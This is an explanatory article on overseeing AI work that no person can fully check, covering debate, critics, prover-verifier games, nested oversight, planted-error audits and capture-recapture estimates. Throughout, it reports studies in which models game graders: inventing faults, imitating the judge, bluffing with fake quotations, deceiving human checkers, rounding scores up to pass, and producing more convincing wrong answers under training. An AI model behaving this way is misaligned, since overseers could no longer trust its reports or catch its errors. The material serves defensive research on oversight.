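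A second model can check the critic's objections before a person sees them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built this into the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model that writes mathematical proofs. The company first trained a model to score proofs and list their problems. This grader could earn its reward by giving a bad proof a low score while listing problems that did not exist. DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score, and based part of the grader's reward on the result. This reduces the grader's reward for inventing faults, but the overseer must also trust the second checker.

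### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for different answers to a question, usually over a few rounds, and a weaker judge picks the winner. A developer can use the verdict directly or train the models to win. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly, so that honest arguments win.

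Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. Debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. This last result is more relevant to technical reports, because a reviewer can usually see the whole report.

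Carro and colleagues ran a new experiment without hidden information. They wrote 100 questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, taking three turns per side of at most 100 words each. Participants chose one of two answers, read a debate and chose again. The researchers recruited participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

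| Set-up | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy, with the consultant arguing for the wrong answer about half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first row and the last two rows are statistically significant, but the first is less impressive than it looks. Its percentages correspond to 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 judges. If debate had only confused the judges and made them guess, their accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. With so few judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Voting gave higher figures, but the researchers calculated them by combining answers from the same experiments. Letting judges discuss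 the debate among themselves produced no measurable improvement.

The judges were right more often when they were confident. Across two of the debate experiments, 61% of all their answers were correct, compared with 74% of the answers they rated at least 75 out of 100 for confidence. An overseer could accept the confident answers and send the others for further checks, but would still accept many wrong ones.

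AI judges benefited less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, which left debate little room to help. The small model's result is more worrying because that model was much weaker than the debaters, as a human overseer would be compared with a superhuman system.

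### Training with a critic

A critic can also be useful during training, when a model has many chances to learn what its judge wrongly accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

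1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, argues that the solution is wrong.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. They also trained one model without a critic and another that earned rewards directly for correct answers.

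| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% (2.1 / 4.7) of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. This gain of two percentage points is small, but the critic also kept accuracy near its peak, which matters more. Without a critic, the model's accuracy fell after the peak as its reward rose. The model learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. An overseer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays stable is safer than one with a brief peak.

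In early runs, the critic also learned to fool the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think that without such limits, the critic will exploit the judge by default. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 also raised the solver's accuracy, but its critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques.

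When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning short, the critic often bluffed, inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate. Replies made no difference in the study by Elasky and colleagues, probably because critics that aren't trained to win bluff less.

The researchers also trained critics with the correct answers, to see what limited the critics' performance. A critic could learn to classify solutions accurately, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. So a critic that can identify what is wrong with an answer may still fail to convince a judge that is weak or rarely changes its verdict.

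The experiment tested only whether the final number was right, not whether the argument was sound, and many reports have no single answer to check.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Debate and critiques both depend on someone being able to locate the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

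For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. The honest debater knows from a fast mathematical test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the number's factors, and the judge doesn't understand it. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. If the judge can examine only one range, it will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

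In a debate between AI models, the honest debater can be right about the conclusion and still lose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that the dishonest side's strategy takes little computing power, while the honest side has to solve a much harder problem to answer it. Asking for every step of the argument isn't always possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version simple enough for a person to judge may be too long even for an AI system to write out. Debaters therefore have to break the problem into parts and show the judge only some of them, which makes the dishonest strategy possible.

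Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 in reply. The first debater, the prover, still breaks its claim into parts. The second, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each part rather than identify the false one. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

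In the example, if exactly one of the million ranges contains a factor, the estimator could give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing it. These chances add up to one, so the estimates are consistent with the number not being prime, even though the estimator can't locate the factor. If the prover can't locate it either, it can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong.

The method's theoretical guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Some true claims may have no such argument, so the prover could fail to establish them. A single small error can overturn the conclusion of a mathematical proof, and the guarantee excludes arguments that are this sensitive. The guarantee is also a theorem about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how language models behave.

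### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Another approach is to train the solver to write work that is easy to check. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) judges them. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on school-level mathematics problems with known answers:

1. The researchers train the verifier to predict whether solutions are correct.
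2. They train a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. They train a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. They add both provers' solutions to the verifier's training data and repeat the process.

Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became easier to follow. People with little time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately, so the training also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. The verifier needed correct answers to learn from, which an overseer doesn't have for work beyond anyone's ability.

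Elasky and colleagues point out that prover-verifier games train models to produce readable reasoning rather than true conclusions. Training with a sneaky prover is meant to keep the two connected, but it can cover only the kinds of deception that prover discovers.

DeepSeekMath-V2 extended the idea to full proofs. DeepSeek used its proof grader's scores to reward a proof writer, and also rewarded the writer for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for the grader to catch. DeepSeek then ran the grader many times on each difficult proof, checked the reported problems with further runs, and used the results as new training data for the grader. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates with a large amount of computing power.

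Running the grader repeatedly doesn't remove a mistake that it makes every time, so the new training data can contain that mistake. DeepSeek had human experts grade the first proofs, and experts also scored the competition results, so there was some human check at the start and end. That check would not be possible for proofs that no expert can grade.

Theorists have studied how few human judgments such a system needs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes protocols by Chen and colleagues, also from 2026, in which a program checks a single prover's claim and consults a person only occasionally. Those protocols treat the person's answers as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human mistakes and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

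Suppose a correctly performed check catches a false claim half the time and never rejects a true one, but the reviewer makes a mistake in one check in ten, which always produces the wrong result. A true claim then passes each check 90% of the time, and a false one 55% of the time. If the reviewer runs ten independent checks and accepts claims that pass at least eight, they will reject about 7% of true claims and accept about 10% of false ones. More checks would lower both error rates, but only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent.

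### When models share errors

Critics, debaters and judges are often versions of the same model or have learned from much the same text. If they have the same blind spot, none of them will report the error. For two graders that each have a miss rate of m, the chance that both miss an error is

m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each grader misses 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), both miss 9%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 20%. If they always miss the same errors, the second grader adds nothing and the figure stays at 30%.

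Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, and that model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. If mistakes keep becoming more similar, replacing an old critic with a stronger one could improve each review but make the reviews less independent. Proof graders have already shown a version of this problem, since each was least accurate on proofs written by the same model.

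One option is to have a model from a different developer check the work. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well one model could detect errors in another's answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family did as well as a much stronger one. On TriviaQA, which requires recalling facts without a list of options, stronger checkers did better. A different model may catch the first one's slip, but it can't correct an error about a fact that both lack. There was no clear trend on school mathematics.

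Carro and colleagues also compared panels of similar and different AI judges. They gave some judges a true background belief and others a false one, then let them discuss a debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who held a correct minority view gave it up in 16.5% of cases, while judges who held a wrong one corrected it in 8.6%. In panels drawn from five models, judges gave up correct minority views in 11.1% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The identical panels' accuracy fell slightly, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers planted the beliefs through instructions, so real shared errors may behave differently.

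Models from different developers still learn from much of the same public text, so an overseer can't assume that their errors are independent. The overseer can measure how often two models both miss the same known errors.

### Testing oversight with weaker models

Nobody can directly test whether people can oversee a system that knows more than any expert, because nobody could tell when the oversight had failed. Researchers therefore have a weak model stand in for the human overseer and a stronger one for the system, and experts who know the right answers check whether the oversight worked.

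Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* partly for this purpose. Its five datasets contain long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Experts marked each solution or sentence as correct or flawed and, for most of the flawed ones, described the error. The researchers then tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 to find suitable combinations. On several tasks Llama 3.3 70B was clearly the weakest, so it could oversee a better but still imperfect model.

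The descriptions show whether a judge that rejects a solution has found the real flaw. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at deciding whether a solution was flawed but worse at saying what the flaw was.

The hardest task used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. An overseer who checks only the verdict would miss the fault in these arguments. The best model identified it in about 40% of them, compared with 26% for individual human experts. The paper's own results table also contains an error. It gives the 40% a margin of error from 74% to 87%, which doesn't include 40% and is identical to the range printed for the medical questions. The paper was published at AAAI, a leading AI conference, so its reviewers presumably missed this.

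Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. In 2025 they had models of different strengths play four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a simulated war game in which an overseer monitors an adviser. They rated overseers and the systems being overseen on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the system is d points ahead, the overseer's chance of winning is

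1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

They then estimated the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. For a final system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the estimated success rate was about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. All four rates fell as the final system became stronger.

Adding more steps does not always help. Suppose catching a fault is easier than hiding one, and this gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at every step. The table shows the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points more capable than the overseer.

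| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Each smaller step is safer, but every added step is another chance to fail, so two steps are best here. If the overseer had no advantage, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. So a chain of overseers helps only when finding a fault is sufficiently easier than hiding it.

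Stand-ins may also make oversight look better or worse than it would be with people. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and the model it judged had similar designs and training, while a person and a superhuman system could differ in ways that lead to other failures. But developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make the stand-in close to the real arrangement. Shared errors would then be the greater danger, because a mistake that one generation misses could get past every later one too.

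## Setting up a review process and measuring what it misses

An overseer who receives more technical work than anyone can check thoroughly still has to decide what to accept. A practical routine is to run quick automatic checks on everything, send the claims that matter most to experts, and examine a random sample of the rest in depth. The overseer also has to measure what this routine misses, because a record of the errors reviewers found doesn't show how many they overlooked.

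### Choosing what to check

The reviewer first lists the technical claims that the document's conclusion depends on. For each one, the reviewer guesses how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm that would do. A check is worth doing early if this quantity is large:

(chance of an error × harm it would do × chance that the check finds it) / time the check takes

For the trial memo, the list might look like this.

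| Claim | Harm if wrong | Chance of an error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 patients per group are enough | The trial will probably miss a real effect | High, because the calculation has several steps | Run the script, then simulate the trial |
| The standard deviation is 10 mmHg | The sample size changes with its square | High, because it depends on one unfamiliar source | Find the source and read the passage |
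| A difference of 5 mmHg is worth detecting | The trial answers the wrong question | Hard to guess, because it is a medical judgment | Ask a clinician |
| The constants are 1.96 and 0.84 | The sample size is somewhat off | Low, because they are standard | Look in a textbook |
| The reference's page numbers are right | Almost none | Moderate | Automatic lookup only |

The guesses can be crude. Running the script comes first on any reasonable numbers, because it takes seconds and could overturn the main recommendation.

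A routine for a steady flow of documents has four stages:

1. Software runs every script, looks up every reference, tests whether reported means are possible and compiles any formal proofs.
2. A model grader lists specific suspected errors and quotes the passage behind each one, and a person confirms or dismisses them.
3. Experts check the highest-ranked claims, even if the earlier stages found nothing wrong with them.
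4. A reviewer takes a random sample of the accepted items and checks them as thoroughly as possible.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a similar order for grading agents, using fixed programs wherever possible, model graders where necessary, and people sparingly to validate the rest.

The sample has to be random because the ranking is based on guesses, and a claim that everyone ranked low may contain an unexpected kind of error. The sample doesn't have to be large. If 6.6% of accepted items are wrong, a thorough check of 30 has an 87% chance of including at least one wrong item, while a check of 10 has about a 50% chance.

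Working out the final verdict from the list of confirmed errors is also safer than asking a model grader for a mark. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested an AI auditor on research projects with planted faults. The auditor flagged one kind of fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the score as far as its instructions required. In 17 of 23 projects, it rounded the overall mark up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. A fixed rule, such as rejecting any document with a confirmed error in a high-ranked claim, prevents both problems.

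### Returning work that nobody can check

Some claims will be impossible for any available reviewer to check. An overseer should return the work if such a claim affects the decision and the author could make it checkable. Typical cases are a result without its data, a script that doesn't run, a source that nobody can obtain, and a proof that gives only a vague phrase for its hardest step.

Reviewers need a way to report that they couldn't follow a derivation. If the form offers only "correct" and "incorrect", they will probably guess. Anthropic advises giving model graders the option of answering "Unknown" when they lack information, and the same option makes sense for people.

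Returning uncheckable work means rejecting some that is correct. This was a serious cost when the author was a person who had spent months on it, but an AI system can usually supply the missing material within minutes. It is cheaper still to ask for it in the original request:

- for a computed number, the data and a script that reproduces it from them
- for a figure, the table of plotted values and the plotting code
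- for a cited claim, the supporting sentence, copied exactly, and its location in the source
- for a theorem, a short formal statement that uses standard library definitions, and a formal proof if possible
- for an experiment, the log of the run that produced each result

*RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, shows how a grader can use such material. Its auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, treats an agent's final report as a set of unverified claims and traces every number to the run that produced it. Three people graded all 396 runs without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts on whether an agent had reproduced a result matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82, which is high enough for sorting a large amount of work but too low for settling a high-stakes case.

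A model's claim that it has checked its own work is not evidence, though graders sometimes treat it as such. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that learned to earn high marks by claiming that their answers were correct. After the researchers told the grader to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each criterion it marked as met, the average score fell.

### How much accepted work is wrong

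If p is the share of items that are correct, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of accepted items that are wrong is

(1 − p)m / ((1 − p)m + p(1 − f)).

Suppose 10% of items are wrong, and a reviewer misses 60% of the wrong items and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 items, the reviewer accepts 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 855 of the 900 correct ones, so about 6.6% of the accepted items are wrong. The table shows what happens if the overseer adds reviewers with the same error rates and accepts only the items that all of them accept.

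| Reviewers | Wrong items accepted | Correct items accepted | Share of accepted items that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| One | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| Two, independent | 36 | 812 | 4.2% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors | 48 | 834 | 5.4% |
| Two, with identical errors | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| Three, independent | 22 | 772 | 2.7% |

A single better reviewer would let through fewer errors than even two independent ones. With a miss rate of 30% and the same false alarm rate, that reviewer would bring the share down to 3.4%. An overseer with money for a second reading may therefore do better to spend it on a reference solution or runnable code for the first reviewer.

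### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

These calculations need a miss rate, and the most direct way to get one is to plant errors. Programmers did this in the 1970s under the name "bebugging". They took the idea from SAGE, a radar system that used a similar method to keep its operators alert. An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. Collect items that experts have confirmed as correct.
2. Make copies, plant one error in each, and keep the originals.
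3. Mix the faulty copies and other, unaltered items into the normal workload, with the usual time limits.
4. Count the planted errors that reviewers missed, by kind, and the correct items that they flagged.
5. Tell the reviewers what they missed, and remove every faulty copy before anyone can use it.

Errors for the audit are best modelled on ones that have slipped through before. The audit can also copy the kinds of errors used in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, which changed a "2.25×" speed-up in an abstract to "2.5×", added "p = 0.08" to a claim of a significant result, and turned "performs comparably to prior methods" into a claim of consistent superiority. The audit should include every kind of error that would matter, because reviewers who catch wrong numbers may still miss invented references.

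If reviewers find every planted error, their miss rate is probably low but may not be zero. With a true miss rate of m, the chance of finding all n errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on m of roughly 3/n.

| Planted errors, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If reviewers catch all 60 planted errors, ten each of six kinds, the overseer can say that the overall miss rate on such a mix is probably below 5%. For any one kind, the overseer can only say that it is probably below 26%.

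The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but repeated runs of a model grader on the same error may not be. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports that a language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. There were three runs on each of 24 faulty prediction models, and the three runs always agreed. The study therefore counted 24 tests instead of 72, which gave a range of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. The one flaw the language model never found was the smallest of its type.

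Tests should also match the conditions in which graders normally work. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro look for three planted errors in each document. The model was unreliable on single documents and far worse on large batches, where it invented some findings and reported them just as confidently. It was least likely to detect the most plausible errors. It may have done worse on large batches because it had to fetch every document from the web. Either way, an overseer who normally gives a grader 50 documents at once should test it on 50 at once. For human reviewers, it is better to spread planted errors over several months, because planting many in one week would make errors unusually common and probably easier to catch.

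A model grader's mark for a faulty copy is useful when compared with its mark for the original. In Alexander's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the original project 82% and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%, so a mark of 90% for a faulty copy would be above the original's mark from Opus but below its mark from Haiku. The only planted error that lowered the marks substantially was a script that generated random numbers and presented them as earthquake data from the US Geological Survey.

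A team that uses the audit items to improve the grader's instructions should report the grader's score on different items. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that tuned a grader on ten cases and found that it fit those ten cases rather than human judgment in general. The grader can also have faults that only reading reveals. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive set-up for the model, the score was 95%.

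### Correcting a pass rate

Once the overseer knows a grader's error rates, they can correct its pass rate, which is usually not the share of work that is correct. If a is the share of items that the grader accepts, the estimate that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends amounts to

p = (a − m) / (1 − m − f).

The single reviewer in the example accepts 91.5% of items, but the share that is correct is (0.915 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60 − 0.05) = 90%.

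The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If reviewers miss 36 of 60 planted errors, the true miss rate could be from about 47% to 71%. With the other numbers unchanged, the share of wrong work could then be from 7% to 15%. The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, so a small mistake in m or f distorts the result more when the grader is weaker.

A grader's error rates also depend on which system produced the work. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models can reverse a comparison, and in one biology case the worse model came out ahead with high confidence. An overseer who changes AI systems therefore has to measure the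 grader's error rates again.

### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

Planted errors test how well reviewers find mistakes, while *capture-recapture* estimates how many real errors remain in a given document. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and check how many have marks.

Suppose two people review a report separately. Anna finds 20 errors, Ben finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Ben found 10 of Anna's 20, which suggests that he finds about half of all errors. His 15 would then be half of the total, so the total is about 30. In general,

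estimated total = (errors found by Anna × errors found by Ben) / errors found by both.

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain.

The reviewers have to work independently, and someone has to remove false alarms and match differently worded descriptions of the same error. The record also has to show who found which errors. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that an estimate using only each inspector's total defect count needs data from several items, while capture-recapture can assess a single item.

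The estimate is usually too low, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a report contains 20 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer finds about 20 errors, and about 16 of them are the same, so together they find about 24. The formula also gives a total of about 24, so the report seems almost clean, but about 16 of its 40 errors remain. The lists overlap mainly because both reviewers found the easy errors, but the formula counts the overlap as evidence that they were thorough. Errors that neither reviewer could ever find don't affect the estimate. The estimate is especially unreliable for two copies of one AI model, because their nearly identical lists would suggest that they had missed almost nothing.

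The formula can instead overestimate how many errors remain if reviewers have different specialities, because a statistician and a clinician, for example, may find few of the same errors. Splitting a document between specialists is a good way to find errors but makes this estimate useless.

Software engineers have tested the method on documents with known numbers of errors. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, took records of real inspections and recombined the inspectors into teams of two to six. Estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough. They recommended a *jackknife* estimator, which allows for errors of varying difficulty. Its simplest form adds to the errors found a fraction of those that only one reviewer found:

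estimated total = errors found + errors found by only one reviewer × (k − 1)/k,

where k is the number of reviewers. If four reviewers find 25 errors, 8 of which only one of them noticed, the estimate is 25 + 8 × 3/4 = 31. With three inspectors, the jackknife was still typically 27% too low. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended this estimator but that the field needed more experience of using it in practice.

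Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that scaling the estimate up by a factor from past reviews helps, but Briand and colleagues found that this correction has theoretical limits, which their data confirmed. With only two reviewers, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. An estimate of 5 remaining errors is a good reason for another review, but errors may remain even when the estimate is zero, so stopping there would be risky.

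A simpler method is to ask reviewers what share of the errors they think they found. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, asked this of 30 professional engineers at Bosch Telecom who had just inspected code with a checklist. The median error of their estimates was zero, so they guessed too high about as often as too low, though any one guess could be far off. The engineers were reading the kind of code they worked with, so there is less reason to trust such guesses from people reviewing unfamiliar material that a model has written fluently.

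### When the grader's score is a training reward

A grader's miss rate may change after a model is trained against it, even if the grader stays the same. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and the grader reliably catches 40 of these errors and reliably misses the other 60. Training with the grader's verdict as the reward discourages the 40 and reinforces the 60. If the model learns to get the 40 right, it makes only 60 errors, but the grader misses all of them, so its miss rate rises from 60% to 100%. If the grader also wrongly rejects 5% of correct items, the pass rate rises from 91.5% to 95.3%, while the share of accepted items that are wrong falls only slightly, from 6.6% to 6.3%.

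Training can also teach a model to produce more convincing errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts as the reward, and withheld a set of correct answers from the grader.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
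| Wrong answers the grader accepted (miss rate) | 65% | 91% |
| Wrong answers that three graders from different developers all accepted | 44% | 55% |

An overseer who saw only the first row would have reported great progress. The experiment was an extreme case, because Zhou stopped the model from reasoning step by step to keep its accuracy low. The gap between the model's pass rate and its accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason, about 84% of its answers were correct at the start, and the gap reached only about 9 percentage points.

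Making the grader commit to its own answer before judging the model's helped most. Its miss rate was then 1%, compared with 72% when the instructions only told it to recompute the answer. But this works only on problems the grader can solve. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise found that more capable graders were exploited less deeply during training, although it compared only 12 combinations of grader and model.

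A grader's false alarms can also spread through training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In one case, the model correctly named the capital of a former state in answer to 12 of its 750 training questions, and a strict grader rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give. Neither the model's overall accuracy nor its refusal rate revealed the problem. A majority vote of five graders caused much the same loss.

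When the grader accepted a wrong answer in this study, the models mostly memorised it for that question and did not carry the error over to others. This is probably because a model can carry over only what it can recognise in new questions, such as the kind of question or the form of an answer. Models can recognise surface cues in the same way, so a grader that rewards them could teach a habit that appears everywhere.

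OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without these words. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit also spread to answers that did not use that personality. An overseer can test a grader in the same way by giving it pairs of answers that differ only in notation, length or number of references.

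Measuring the grader once is not enough, because it can miss more errors as the model improves. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on plausible-looking errors, one grader working without reference answers missed 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a workable schedule in which the training grader and a stronger grader from a different model family mark the same new answers every 20 training steps. A constant difference between their scores may only mean that one is more lenient. If the training grader's scores rise while the other's fall, the model is learning to score well with the training grader without giving better answers. The stronger grader can also miss errors, so people still need to check some of the answers.

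The sample for those checks should come mainly from answers the grader accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a grader's own feedback can't reduce wrongly accepted answers without also losing correct ones, and proposes using audits of accepted answers to correct the training. Some auditors should work without the grader's marking scheme. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model scored higher than the original model under the marking scheme but lost when strong graders compared the two without it, because the scheme left out qualities such as factual precision and conciseness.

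New outputs alone make a poor audit set, for a reason that Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, work out in detail. Suppose an acceptable report needs real references and correct calculations, and the overseer judges a reference checker by how well its scores separate acceptable reports from unacceptable ones. As the model stops inventing references, nearly all of the remaining failures have wrong calculations, which the checker was never meant to catch. If q is the share of unacceptable reports whose references are fine, even a perfect reference checker scores

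1 − q/2,

where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When q rises from 0.2 to 0.96, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.52, although the checker is as good as ever. In one of their experiments, a checker of answer formats fell from 0.92 to 0.51 in this way, yet it still classified nearly all format errors correctly when the researchers tested it on them directly.

If an overseer retrains the checker on the latest reports, which contain hardly any invented references, the checker might miss such references when a new model starts producing them again. The overseer can guard against this by keeping a permanent collection of old failures, adding each new kind as it appears, and testing the checker on every kind separately.
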